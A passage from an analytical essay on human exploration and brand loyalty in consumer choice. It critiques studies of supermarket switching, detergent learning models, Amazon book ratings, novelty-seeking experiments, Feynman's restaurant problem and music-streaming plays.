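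Differences within a person over time are harder to exclude. If a shopper switches half the time in some phases and a tenth of the time in others, her own record will show the same decline. Such phases might occur because she has a lodger for six months or shares her card with a partner who likes variety. The stable overall rate rules out a steady trend across the five years, but not phases that come and go. The BBC's *Do supermarkets know more about us than we do?*, an account by the researchers, adds that people who switch coffee are more likely to change yogurt and detergent as well. A house move, a new local store or a tighter budget could cause all three changes at once.

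Empty shelves could produce the pattern too. Love says he doesn't know why people eventually break a run, and suggests that the usual product may be missing from the shelf. Suppose a completely loyal shopper's coffee is out of stock on one trip in ten, and she buys the same substitute each time. She usually switches straight back on the next trip. In her record, the probability of switching is 50% right after a switch, 18% after one repeat and 11% after two, although her preferences never change and she learns nothing. A short discount on a rival brand would produce a similar pattern. The researchers' BBC account says that further analysis ruled out price and habit as explanations, but that doesn't rule out stock-outs.

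The coupon results are harder to explain with empty shelves, because a loyal shopper who has just returned to her usual coffee has no special reason to want an unfamiliar one. Love's team ran two studies. The first used existing data that didn't include ignored coupons, so the team measured how quickly customers used the ones they redeemed. Customers on a long run were faster to redeem coupons for the product they already bought, whereas customers early in a run were faster with coupons for something new. In the second study, the team sent instant-coffee drinkers coupons for a different brand, and those who had recently switched were twice as likely to use them.

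That twofold difference compares different people, though, so differences between shoppers could again explain it. Suppose the frequent switchers in the example use 10% of coupons for new brands and the infrequent ones use 2%, regardless of what they bought last. Shoppers who have just switched would use 8.7% of these coupons and those with five repeats 3.7%, a ratio of 2.4, even though a run has no effect on anyone. Comparing shoppers with the same long-run switching rate would be fairer. Better still, a supermarket could break some people's runs at random, for example with a free jar of another brand, and see whether they became more open to a third.

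### Preferences that follow choices

Love thinks that what people first buy is fairly arbitrary, and that they then adjust their preferences to match. For example, someone who happens to buy a BMW comes to prefer BMWs. This reverses the usual explanation, in which people choose according to preferences they already have.

*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) reviews the evidence that choices shape preferences. In the classic experiment, people rate a set of items such as snacks, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item goes up and that of the rejected one goes down. But ratings are noisy, so the choice may only reveal a preference that already existed. If a person rates two snacks 6 when her true ratings are 7 and 5, she will probably choose the one she likes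 more, and her second ratings will probably move towards 7 and 5.

Later experiments avoided the problem by using choices that could not reveal existing preferences. In one, participants chose between hidden holiday destinations and were then told which one they had picked. They gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, although the experimenters had assigned these at random. These experiments are reasonable evidence that choosing something can itself make people like it more.

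Hornsby and Love turned the idea into a model called Coherency Driven Choice. It describes each option by its attributes, such as the taste of a beer and the colour of its label, and gives the person an ideal value p and an attention weight w for each attribute. With two attributes, the appeal of an option o is

−γ × √[w₁(o₁ − p₁)² + w₂(o₂ − p₂)²]

where γ sets how strongly distance from the ideal affects choice. A softmax rule converts appeal into choice probabilities. After each choice, the model changes p and w slightly, in whatever direction would have made that choice more probable. It needs no information about whether the person enjoyed the beer.

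For example, two beers might have the same taste, 0.2, but label colours of 0.8 and 0.2. A person who starts with an ideal of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 for both taste and colour has a 50% chance of choosing each beer. If she picks the first, with γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, her ideal colour moves from 0.500 to 0.505. Her ideal taste doesn't change, because the beers taste the same. The softmax probability of her choosing the same beer again is now 50.1%. As she makes more choices, her ideal moves closer to that beer and her attention shifts towards colour.

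Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices between options like these, and the model ended up strongly preferring one type because of some accidental early choices. This lock-in is partly due to the simulation's choice rule, which took the favourite 19 times in 20 and otherwise picked at random. Under that rule, even a tiny lead gives the favourite nearly 98% of choices, whereas under softmax a lead of 50.1% leaves the next choice close to 50-50.

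Two experiments also tested the model on people. In the first, participants designed a toy robot and later judged patterns they had never seen. They tended to prefer a pattern if it was on the back of their own robot, especially if it set that robot apart from others. In the second, participants chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidates liked cats or dogs. When they later learned the chosen candidate's position on an issue such as abortion, they were more likely to agree with it, whether it was left-wing or right-wing.

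These results support the claim that a choice can change preferences for attributes the person wasn't considering. They are less informative about the size of the effect among supermarket shoppers, who eat the yogurt they buy and can find out that they dislike it. The model also doesn't easily explain why a broken run seems, in Love's words, to "reset". After twenty purchases of one coffee, a single purchase of another would move the shopper's ideal back only a little, unless she learned far faster than in the simulation. Memory might also contribute to repetition, since Hornsby and Love (2022) found in *Sequential consumer choice as multi-cued retrieval* that what online shoppers add to their baskets depends partly on what their last choice brings to mind.

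If preferences do follow choices, the effect could be mistaken for generalisation. Buying three hoppy beers would move a shopper's ideal towards hops and make her more likely to try a fourth, even if none of the three was especially good. A shopper who generalises from experience would be put off by three poor ones. When a shopper buys a fourth, a loyalty card record can't distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't show whether she liked the first three.

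### Whether curiosity should grow during a run

The conflict with the uncertainty bonus depends on whether the shopper expects products to change. The players Guo and Yu studied seemed to expect their payouts to change, but a jar of instant coffee may be much the same from one year to the next.

Suppose a shopper values her usual coffee at 0.75 throughout a run of purchases. A rival coffee has an estimated mean of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so its value is 0.70 when b, the weight on uncertainty, is 1. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, she picks the rival 38% of the time. If she thinks coffees change, and the variance of her belief about the rival grows by 0.0025 with each purchase of her usual brand, its uncertainty reaches 0.20 after twelve purchases and she picks it 62% of the time. If she thinks the rival never changes, its uncertainty stays at 0.10 and her chance of picking it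 stays at 38%. Uncertainty-driven exploration therefore predicts that switching becomes more likely during a run only for shoppers who believe the products are changing.

It can even accompany a fall in the switching rate. Suppose half of the coffees a shopper tries suit her and half don't. After each purchase, she switches with probability 0.1 if the coffee suits her and 0.5 if it doesn't. Her switching rate then falls from 30% at the start of a run to 12% after five repeats, as in the table above. Fitting a model to each shopper separately cannot remove this effect, because the mixture is now among the products she tries rather than among shoppers. Her long runs are the ones in which she found a coffee she liked, just as the diner returned after good meals and left after bad ones.

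The coupon results also fit this account. A shopper who has just switched coffees is less likely to have found one she likes, so an offer on another is more attractive to her than to someone who has bought twenty jars of the same coffee in a row and has little to gain from switching.

The stable rate of switching over five years is harder to explain by learning alone. Someone who tries one coffee after another from a fixed range should eventually learn which she likes and stop switching, particularly after 50 or more purchases. She might continue if new products kept arriving or she forgot what the old ones were like. But many of the later switches probably had other causes, such as discounts, products being out of stock or a wish for variety.

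So the supermarket pattern is compatible with uncertainty-driven exploration but is not good evidence for it. To separate learning from preferences that follow choices, an analyst would need to know how much people enjoyed what they bought. For example, if a shopper buys a coffee by accident, dislikes it, and still becomes more likely to buy it again, her preference is following her choice.

### Learning models fitted to detergent purchases

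Marketing economists have modeled what households believe about each brand and fitted these models to records of purchases and prices. Much of this work builds on the model in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Erdem and Keane, 1996). Each household has an estimate of the quality of every detergent brand and some uncertainty about that estimate. It updates both by Bayes' rule after using the brand, as the diner does. Households also learn about quality from advertisements, but these are less reliable than using the detergent.

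Households in the model think ahead, so buying an unfamiliar brand has an extra value that Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, call the gain from trial. Suppose a familiar detergent has a known quality of 0.70 and a new one is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.30, which one purchase will reveal. The new brand has an average quality of 0.60, so the household expects to lose 0.10 in quality by trying it. Half the time, though, the new brand is better by 0.20, and the household can buy it from then on. The expected gain is 0.10 for each later purchase, or 1.00 over ten, which is ten times the expected loss.

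Risk aversion has the opposite effect. If a household dislikes varying quality, an uncertain brand loses value in proportion to s², its uncertainty squared. Leaving out price, the value of a brand is roughly

expected quality − r × s² + gain from trial

where r measures risk aversion. The uncertainty bonus is then what remains of the gain from trial after subtracting the risk penalty, and it can be negative. With r = 1 and s = 0.30, for instance, the penalty is 0.09. A gain from trial of 0.15 would leave a bonus of 0.06, and one of 0.05 would leave a malus of 0.04.

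Erdem and Keane fitted the model to purchases of liquid detergent by 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, between 1986 and 1988. The data covered seven brands, three of them new, and meters on the households' televisions recorded the advertisements they saw. The estimates indicated that households were averse to risk, which discouraged them from buying unfamiliar brands. Ching and colleagues explain that households also had fairly precise expectations of new detergents, which would limit the gain from trying one. These results are closer to those of the restaurant experiment by Aziz and colleagues, where less informative ratings reduced first tries, than to what a simple taste for uncertainty would produce.

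The evidence that households plan ahead is weak. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the forward-looking model scored 7,378 and a version in which households consider only the current purchase scored 7,384. Both fit much better than a standard model with a running average of past purchases, which scored 7,531. Erdem and Keane also tried to estimate how much a household values next week compared with this week, but their estimate of 1.001 had a standard error of 0.02, which is too imprecise to be useful. They instead assumed a weekly value of 0.995, at which a benefit a year away counts for 77% as much as one today. At 0.96, about two standard errors below the estimate, it counts for only 12%.

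Shoppers may also be unable to do the calculation. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that Hauser, who studied nappy purchases with Lin and Zhang, objects that models like these have people solving problems in seconds, in a supermarket aisle, that computers cannot solve. A household might use a simpler method, such as scoring each brand separately and adding a bonus for uncertainty.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers cannot tell from purchase records alone which model is right. Ching and colleagues discuss the econometrician Gary Chamberlain's result that a complicated enough pattern of differences between people can always reproduce the apparent effect of past choices. They add that the strength of risk aversion relative to the gain from trial can't be inferred from raw purchases. Frequent switching may mean that households are experimenting, or that they have learned two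 detergents are equally good and now buy whichever is cheaper. Every estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how tastes vary and how people learn.

### Separating learning from switching costs

The detergent model assumed, for example, that households had the same underlying tastes. *Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity* (Osborne, 2007) also used detergent purchases around the launch of three products, but allowed households to differ in their tastes, price sensitivity and expectations of the new products. Its model also included switching costs, meaning anything that makes it less attractive to buy a different product from last time.

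Osborne separates learning from switching costs by looking at when a household tried a new product. Suppose two households both bought their old detergent last week, but one tried the new product two months ago. Their last purchases are the same, so switching costs affect them equally. If they still respond differently to the new product, and their tastes were otherwise alike, the difference could come from what one household learned by trying it.

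The estimates suggest that households had similar expectations of the new detergents before trying them and very different opinions afterward. Osborne then simulated what would happen if everyone already knew how much they would like each product. The new products' market shares rose by between 24% and 58%, which means that many households didn't buy a new detergent because they didn't know they would like it. Removing switching costs raised the shares by between 12% and 23%. When Osborne left switching costs out of the model, the estimated effect of learning fell to between 9.9% and 34%, so omitting one mechanism also distorts the estimate of the other.

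Shoppers who buy a new product and then drop it may look as if they tried it out and were disappointed, even when they had other reasons. New products often start at a low price, and a bargain hunter will buy one at launch and stop when the price goes up. A variety seeker will buy it early and then switch to something else, even if it was excellent. Osborne's model includes both types, and he estimates the effects of habit and variety seeking from periods long after a launch, when shoppers have little left to learn about the product.

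### Loyalty, search or learning

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that shoppers' tendency to buy what they bought last time remained after flexible controls for differences in taste. The flexibility matters because a model that assumes tastes follow a single bell curve would fit the two kinds of shopper in the earlier example badly and might attribute the leftover persistence to past purchases.

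They also found that the tendency did not come from temporary changes in taste that last for several shopping trips. Discounts help to test this. If someone buys a rival margarine only because it is half price, her taste hasn't changed. If she keeps buying it once the price is back to normal, the purchase itself has probably affected her, because with fixed tastes alone she would go back to her old brand.

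State dependence could still have several causes. A purchase may make a shopper loyal to the product, give her information about its quality, or save her the trouble of looking at alternatives. *The Asymmetric Information Model of State Dependence* formalises the last idea. In its model, a shopper knows about the option she chose before and decides whether to search for information about the other one. If both brands improve by the same amount, the difference between them is unchanged, so an ordinary model of state dependence predicts no effect on repeat purchases. In the paper's model, a shopper who notices only her own brand's improvement has less reason to search, so she is more likely to buy that brand again.

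The effects of loyalty and learning should also differ as shoppers gain experience. Shoppers learn less from each additional jar of coffee, as the diner did from each additional meal, so the effect of learning should fade, whereas loyalty to the last purchase can persist. Dubé and colleagues concluded that their data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning. That agrees with Love's view that choices reinforce themselves, although loyalty might also come from enjoying the product.

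The size of the effect is still uncertain, and the soft-drink results from Dano and colleagues suggest it may be small. As with food deliveries, the start of the record also complicates the estimate, because a household's last purchase before the data begin depends on its tastes. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) showed in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that common shortcuts for handling this problem can distort the estimated state dependence by a factor of up to 2 or 2.5, even in fairly long records.

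Osborne's evidence for learning and the contrary result from Dubé and colleagues need not conflict. Osborne studied new products, whereas people who have bought the same few brands for years may have little left to learn about them. An analyst looking for exploration in supermarket data is therefore more likely to find it in the first few months after a product's launch than in purchases of brands that shoppers have bought for years.

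## Book purchases and controlled experiments on similar choices

People buy the same coffee for years, but few buy the same novel twice. Almost every book in a reader's record is new to her, so counting first tries would make every reader seem to be constantly exploring. A more useful measure is how much each new book differs from the ones she already knows. A fan of Nordic crime has a good idea of what she will get from another Nordic crime novel, but would be less sure what to expect from a history of mathematics.

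In *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection* (2026), Gong, Boorman, Shen and Huskey analysed 2,083,630 ratings of 416,797 books by 35,478 Amazon users, and also ran an experiment in which people chose among 225 books. They concluded that readers generalise from books they have enjoyed and also favour books whose value is uncertain. The evidence for generalisation is fairly good. The Amazon evidence that readers favour uncertainty is much weaker than it looks, because of what the researchers compared each chosen book with.

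### Measuring how different two books are

Gong and colleagues collected each book's synopsis from Goodreads and used a language model to convert it into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers treated these numbers as coordinates and measured exploration as the straight-line distance between a reader's successive books.

As a check, 248 people judged the similarity of pairs drawn from 22 of the books. Their judgements correlated at 0.54 with the distances, so the distances account for about 29% of the variation in how different the books seemed. A synopsis reveals a book's subject and plot but little about its prose. If a reader follows her favourite novelist from a spy thriller to a family saga, the distance will be large, although she is taking little risk.

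Successive books were 1.17 apart on average, compared with 1.30 for random pairs. The difference is only 10%, but with two million choices there is no doubt that it is real. However, a romance reader and a military-history reader whose tastes never change would both have short distances between successive books, so the difference is not evidence of learning. Shuffling the order of each reader's books would give a better baseline, because it keeps the reader's lasting tastes and removes any effect of the sequence.

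The records are ratings, although UC Davis, the senior author's university, describes them as purchases. The order of the books is uncertain because someone may rate a book months after finishing it or rate many books in one evening. The researchers excluded people who gave more than a tenth of their ratings at the same moment, and they got similar results from verified records alone. They also kept only people with 30 to 300 ratings, so the findings describe unusually active reviewers.

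### Learning which kinds of book to read

To model generalisation, Gong and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the value of an untried option from the values of similar ones. The similarity of two books at distance d is

k = exp(−d² / 2L²)

where L, the length-scale, sets how far a reader generalises. Similarity is 1 for identical synopses and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The researchers set L to 1 for the Amazon data.

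Suppose a reader has rated only one book, and gave it r stars more than she usually gives. If the noise in ratings has a variance of 1, her estimate for another book, also relative to her usual rating, is

m = k × r / 2

The division by 2 accounts for the noise in a single rating. If a reader gave the first book one star more than usual, m is 0.50 for a book with an identical synopsis, about 0.25 for one at the typical distance of a reader's next book, and 0.21 for a random one. With this length-scale, the model barely distinguishes the books readers choose from random ones.

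Readers tended to choose a book more similar to the previous one when they had rated the previous one highly. The effect was small on Amazon, where a rating one standard deviation higher went with a distance between consecutive books 0.04 standard deviations shorter, compared with 0.34 in the experiment. The analysis let both the average distance and the response to ratings vary by reader, so lasting differences between readers cannot explain the result.

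Sequels might explain some of the pattern in book purchases. Someone who loved the first volume of a fantasy saga will probably buy the second, and the two synopses will mention the same characters and places. Her good experience taught her about that story rather than about fantasy in general. Sequels are a less likely explanation for the experiment's results, because its 225 books came from many genres.

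Readers also gave slightly higher ratings as they read more, as we would expect if people learn what suits them. Love's theory that preferences follow choices would also explain this. The researchers tested this explanation using average ratings on Goodreads, which were also higher for the books a reader chose later. But the correlation was only 0.03, and a reader could achieve the same improvement by following Amazon's recommendations without learning anything about her own tastes.

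### Adding an uncertainty bonus

A Gaussian process also supplies the uncertainty, s. It starts at 1 for a reader with no history, and after one book it is

s = √(1 − k²/2)

A book that closely resembles the one she has read has an s of about 0.71, and one that is nothing like it has an s near 1. A book's value is then m + b × s, the same rule as for the diner's restaurants.

Gong and colleagues compared this model with one that had no bonus. They scored how well each predicted a reader's next choice, on a scale where 0 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

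| Data | Generalisation only | Generalisation and uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.015 | 0.107 |
| Experiment | 0.116 | 0.165 |

Each Amazon prediction was between two options, so random guessing gives the chosen book a probability of 50%. A fit of 0.015 is equivalent to raising that probability to 50.5%, and a fit of 0.107 to raising it to 53.9%. In the experiment, random guessing among 225 books gives the chosen one a probability of 0.44%. The generalisation model raises this to about 0.8%, and the bonus raises it to about 1.1%.

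The researchers estimated L, b and the softmax temperature T separately for each person in the experiment, but set all three to 1 for the Amazon data. The Amazon comparison can therefore show that a bonus of 1 predicts better than a bonus of 0, but not how much readers care about uncertainty.

### The trouble with an average book

Amazon's records do not show which other books a reader considered, so the researchers compared each chosen book with an artificial alternative whose features were the average of all the books' features, much as Schulz and colleagues had done with the Deliveroo orders. They acknowledge that this introduces biases that are hard to detect. The distances they report are enough for a rough estimate of one bias's effect.

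An average lies in the middle of the things it averages, so it is closer to most of them than they are to each other. If half the books on a row of shelves are at position 0 and half are at position 10, their average position is 5. The squared distance from there to any book is 25, but the squared distance between two random books is equally likely to be 0 or 100, which averages 50. The same two-to-one ratio holds in 384 dimensions.

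Random pairs of books have a mean distance of 1.301 and a standard deviation of 0.090, so their average squared distance is about 1.70. The average squared distance from a random book to the artificial one is therefore half that, or about 0.85. Successive choices have a mean distance of 1.170 and a standard deviation of 0.155, so their average squared distance is 1.39. Putting these figures into the formula for s, with one past book, gives the following.

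| Option | Average squared distance from the past book | Uncertainty, s |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial average book | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Typical next choice | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Random book | 1.70 | 0.95 |

The next book a reader chooses is typically more uncertain than the artificial book it is compared with, so a model with a bonus for uncertainty will predict the choice better. But a random book is even more uncertain, so a reader who picked books at random would appear to seek uncertainty more strongly than the people on Amazon did.

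With b and T equal to 1, and ignoring differences in m, the model would give the dart-thrower's second book a probability of 51.6%, for a fit of about 0.05. The problem gets worse as she reads more. If she has read ten random books, all at average distances from one another, s is about 0.52 for the artificial book and 0.83 for a new random one. The model then gives her actual choice a probability of 58%, for a fit of about 0.21. That is about twice the reported 0.107, even though she has no interest in uncertainty.

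These figures are rough because real distances vary and real readers do not choose at random, but they show that the improvement on Amazon could come entirely from the artificial alternative. The same flaw may have made generalisation look weaker than it is. After a book the reader rated one star above her usual, the artificial book has an m of 0.33 and her typical next choice has 0.25, so the generalisation model wrongly predicts that she will prefer the artificial one.

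Real books would make better alternatives. An analyst could pair each choice with a book that other people bought in the same week, preferably one about as popular. A random chooser would then have no built-in tendency towards uncertain options, so any remaining preference for them would be more meaningful. The reader might still never have heard of the alternative.

### Books with few or divided ratings

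Gong and colleagues also found that when readers on Amazon chose a book less similar to their previous one, it tended to have fewer ratings on Goodreads, and those ratings tended to vary more.

However, the relationships are tiny. The standardised coefficient is −0.053 for the number of ratings (on a logarithmic scale) and 0.026 for their variance. A book whose logged number of ratings is one standard deviation lower is about 0.008 further from the previous choice, compared with an average distance of 1.17. On its own, the logged number of ratings explains about 0.3% of the variation in distance, and the variance of the ratings, also on its own, explains less than 0.1%.

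It is also unclear how these results relate to a bonus, because they cover only the books people chose, not the ones they passed over. Among the chosen books, obscure ones were slightly further from the reader's last book than popular ones. That could happen if obscure books have more unusual synopses, as a book on lighthouse maintenance would. Popular series would contribute too, since a bestselling sequel has many ratings and a synopsis much like its predecessor's.

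Readers also could not see the Goodreads figures on Amazon's product pages. The researchers treat these figures as a measure of how well known a book was, which is plausible, but a book's rating count keeps growing after people buy it. A novel that was obscure when an early reader bought it may have had 100,000 ratings by the time the researchers collected the data.

### Choosing among 225 books

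The experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers knew what was on offer. They recruited 250 people and analysed data from 245. Each participant saw a 15 × 15 grid in which every cell held a book, with similar books placed near each other. In each of 15 rounds, the participant clicked on a cell, read a synopsis of about 150 words and rated it from 1 to 9. The page had no recommendations, bestseller lists or reviews.

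The uncertainty bonus also improved predictions here. This result is more credible than the one from Amazon because it rests on a comparison with all the real alternatives. The researchers predicted each choice with a model fitted to the participant's other choices, so the extra parameter did not automatically improve the fit.

Boredom is still a serious alternative explanation. Someone tired of vampires after three of them will click on a distant part of the grid, which is also where s is highest. The model has no term for satiation, so her move would look like an effect of the bonus. A good test would make participants thoroughly familiar with two genres, bore them with one, and check whether they then preferred an unfamiliar genre to the other familiar one.

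Participants also risked only a minute on a dull synopsis, which is less than the money and several evenings they would risk by buying a novel, so people might explore more in the experiment than in a bookshop. The 225 books all had average ratings above four stars on Goodreads, which made a very bad outcome less likely. Every participant had the same number of clicks, so the researchers could not check whether people explored more when they had more choices ahead of them.

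### Curiosity traits and the meaning of temperature

After choosing books, the participants completed a questionnaire on five kinds of curiosity. Gong and colleagues focus on joyous exploration (pleasure in learning new things) and thrill-seeking (willingness to take risks for intense experiences). People who scored higher on joyous exploration had larger uncertainty bonuses (standardised coefficient 0.23, p = 0.005) and somewhat lower temperatures (−0.16, p = 0.049), while those who scored higher on thrill-seeking had higher temperatures (0.20, p = 0.015).

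Testing five traits against two parameters took ten tests, and chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 p-values below 0.05. There were three, so some of the links are probably real. They are weak, since a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people.

The link with thrill-seeking suggests that the temperature reflects something lasting about a person. The researchers argue from this link that the temperature measures more than inattention or noise, but people can also differ lastingly in how carelessly they click. If thrill-seekers get impatient with questionnaires and choose cells without much thought, their temperatures will be high and will correlate with thrill-seeking, even though the randomness serves no purpose. To establish random exploration, researchers would need to find that the randomness increases when information is more useful, as in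 the Horizon Task.

The uncertainty bonus is similarly ambiguous. Participants high in joyous exploration enjoyed the synopses more overall, mainly because they got more enjoyment from books unlike the one before. Huskey told UC Davis that curiosity "not only makes you seek out more novel information" but also seems to make people more likely to enjoy it. If so, curious people may choose unusual books because they expect to like them. The model starts with the same expected enjoyment for every unread book, so this preference would appear in the model as an uncertainty bonus. For these readers, past experience may suggest that an unfamiliar subject is the best option.

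Many participants had an estimated bonus close to zero, the lowest value the model allowed. Gong and colleagues interpret these participants as people who do not explore in a directed way. Some of them may dislike uncertainty, but this would not appear in the estimates. Because the estimates could not be negative, an average bonus above zero is not surprising in itself.

### Novelty that teaches nothing

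Even a clear preference for unfamiliar books would not show whether readers want information or just enjoy new things. A pub with a guest beer that changes every week and never comes back illustrates the difference. After twenty weeks, a regular knows quite well how good the guest beers are on average. If her uncertainty about that average started at 0.30 and shrank as the diner's did, it is now 0.07. Someone who drank them for information would have little reason to order another, but someone who enjoys new things would carry on, because every beer is still new.

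Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues built an experiment around this difference in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants moved through a network of images by clicking on one of three discs below each image. A short path led to a reward, and some wrong turns led to traps. One action led into a set of 50 images, where most clicks brought up another image at random. These images were new at first but contained nothing useful.

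Participants had to reach a reward five times. They knew there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made it practically impossible to find more than one. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc reward, so they had good reason to keep looking for something better. Another 17 found the 4-franc reward straight away and had no financial reason to explore further.

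The people with the 2-franc reward searched longest and spent the most time among the random images. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds, although someone seeking information would have gradually lost interest. Even some of those with the 4-franc reward kept going back to the random images. They were not simply lost, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path to the reward correctly.

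Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted three models that differed only in what made an image attractive: how rarely the person had seen it (novelty), how much it changed their beliefs about where each click led (information), or surprise. The novelty model best predicted most people's choices in each of the three reward groups. It predicted just over 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

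This is good evidence that novelty can attract people after it has stopped being informative, at least on a screen where the next image is a click away. But the sample was small, and the researchers say their model, which has about 30 parameters, summarizes the data and may not reflect how people think. They also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions. They regarded this as inattention, but a few of those people may have been the keenest explorers.

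The book data cannot show whether readers are trying to find out what they like or seeking novelty, because the bonus in the Gaussian process model would capture either motive. The difference matters for predicting a reader's next choice. A reader who wants to find out whether she likes beekeeping may try three books on it before deciding, while one who wants novelty will move on to another subject, such as glaciers, after the first.

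### When people prefer what they know

Using a single bonus also implies that people respond to uncertainty in the same way whether they know a lot or almost nothing. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* suggests otherwise, because people in its experiment avoided the lesser-known card table when overall uncertainty was highest. Participants explored four tables with two decks each to learn which deck at each table contained more cards of a given colour. They earned nothing while exploring, which removed the usual conflict between learning and earning. They then earned 25 cents for each correct answer in a test that could come at any point after the first ten cards.

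The researchers calculated each participant's uncertainty about each table from the cards that participant had seen. People switched from choosing the more uncertain table to choosing the better-known one when their combined uncertainty about the two tables offered passed 92% of its maximum. At that point, someone equally unsure about both tables would have been about two-thirds confident of their answer for each.

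The researchers suggest that this saves mental effort, because when everything is unclear it may be easier to learn about one table before starting on another. The people who learned best were also the most likely to avoid uncertainty when it was very high, which supports this idea. But avoidance did not seem to help them directly, since among people equally inclined to approach uncertainty at other times, those who avoided it more did worse in the test. High uncertainty was most common early in a round, but the result held when the researchers controlled for trial number.

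People who take up a new kind of book may show a similar pattern. Someone who has never read poetry might read several volumes by one poet before trying others. Her record would show little exploration at first, then more, then less again as she settles on her favourites. A model with a constant uncertainty bonus would average over these phases, so its estimate of the bonus could be zero even for someone who strongly avoids uncertainty in one phase and strongly seeks it in another.

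The experiment also shows why the number of past choices can be a poor measure of uncertainty. People who sought uncertainty tended to choose the table they had seen more often, because they kept returning to tables where the decks were hard to tell apart. In an ordinary purchase record, this would look like a preference for the familiar. For example, a reader on her fifth book about quantum mechanics may be far less sure of what she thinks than she was after one romance.

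### How many meals remain

Field records can rarely test the remaining signature of exploration, that people should explore more when they have more choices ahead. In *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies* (Christian, Russek and Griffiths, 2026), 2,520 people played a visitor spending 7, 14 or 28 nights in a city. Each night they either tried a new restaurant or went back to the best one so far. A single visit revealed a restaurant's exact quality, which never changed.

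The physicist Richard Feynman had worked out the best strategy in the 1970s in notes that nobody could interpret until recently. Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that n nights remain including tonight, and that the best restaurant so far has quality q. Going back there every night is worth n × q in total. Trying a new restaurant tonight is worth 1/2 on average, and the visitor can spend the other n − 1 nights at whichever of the two is better, which is worth (1 + q²)/2 per night on average. The two plans are equally good when

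q = √n / (√n + 1)

The visitor should stop exploring once the quality of the best restaurant so far is above a threshold, which is 0.84 with 28 nights left, 0.73 with seven and 0.50 on the last night. Someone whose favourite has a quality of 0.70 should try somewhere new if she has six or more nights left and go back to her favourite if she has five or fewer.

People's thresholds are hard to observe late in a visit, because by then nearly everyone has found a good restaurant. By chance, only one visitor in 64 would reach the last of seven nights without finding a restaurant above 0.50. In most games, Christian and colleagues therefore secretly capped the quality of new restaurants for part of the visit, so that more people still had a reason to explore near the end.

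Participants became less willing to explore as their stay ran out, but their thresholds didn't quite match Feynman's solution. They fell in a straight line with the proportion of nights remaining. In Feynman's solution, the threshold with seven nights left is the same whether those nights are a whole holiday or the last quarter of a month. Participants treated the start of a short stay much more like the start of a long one. Their strategy still came close to the best possible score.

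They also explored more in the first few nights than the straight line predicts. Christian and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to commit to the first restaurant they tried because each person played only once. Earlier experiments in which participants played many times did not show this extra early exploration.

The researchers assigned the length of the stay at random, so adventurous people were no more likely to get a long one. The thresholds also account for how good the visitor's best restaurant was, which separates the effect of the time left from the effect of favourites improving as people search. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people adjust exploration to how many choices they have left. But it cannot show whether they prefer more uncertain options, because all the untried restaurants in a game were equally uncertain.

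Amazon's readers usually have no fixed date when they will stop choosing books. A student about to finish a course, or someone whose e-book subscription ends next week, may expect to stop soon, but the ratings do not record this. If readers' choices become more alike over the years, an approaching end is therefore unlikely to be the reason for most of them.

The game also leaves out boredom, as Christian told Scientific American in *How math can help you decide what to order for dinner*. The best plan in the game is to settle on one restaurant and eat there every remaining night, which few people would enjoy for three weeks. Near the end of a long stay, a real visitor might try somewhere new when a player in the game would not, even if she doesn't expect to use what she learns.

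## Music-streaming records

Trying a new song takes far less money and time than trying a new book, because a subscriber to a music service pays nothing extra and can skip a dull song after ten seconds. She may play a song she likes dozens of times, so her record shows how her response to it changes. Her skips also give a rough measure of enjoyment, which purchase records lack. The main difficulty with streaming records is that the service, rather than the listener, often picks the songs.

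Exploring can even benefit a listener immediately. Suppose her favourite song is worth 0.70 to her and a new one is equally likely to be worth 0.90 or 0.30. If she had to hear the new song to the end, she would expect to lose 0.10. But if she can recognise a bad song after a tenth of its length and go back to her favourite, she loses only 0.04 on a bad song and gains 0.20 on a good one. She therefore expects to gain 0.08 from this one play, even if she never hears the song again. Being able to skip bad songs also gives her a reason to favour songs of uncertain quality. So a listener may try many new songs without caring about what she learns for later.

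It is also often unclear whether the listener or the recommender is exploring. On radio-style services, the recommender decides when to play a familiar song and when to play a new one (Abdollahpouri and Essinger, 2018, *Towards Effective Exploration/Exploitation in Sequential Music Recommendation*). Spotify's users can also search for music themselves, and Anderson, Maystre and colleagues report that user-guided listening and recommendations both make up a substantial amount of activity (2020, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*). A listener's first play of a song may therefore reflect the recommender's exploration, as with new restaurants on Uber Eats. Skips are also hard to interpret, because someone who has just searched for a song has little reason to skip it.

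### Forty plays of a new song

In *Discovery Dynamics*, researchers at the streaming service Deezer studied how people respond to new songs over repeated plays. To find songs that listeners were unlikely to know, they chose seven albums released on 19 November 2021, with 124 tracks in total. They followed the albums for two months, kept only cases in which one person had played one song at least 40 times, and used the first 40 plays. This left 125,000 listeners and over nine million plays, including skips. They counted a play as a listen if it lasted at least 30 seconds.

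The probability of listening rose at first, peaked at around the twelfth play and then declined. For 30 classic rock albums, such as The Beatles' *Let It Be*, it fell steadily from the start. The researchers had chosen these albums because most people would already know them, so the contrast suggests that the early rise is related to getting to know a song.
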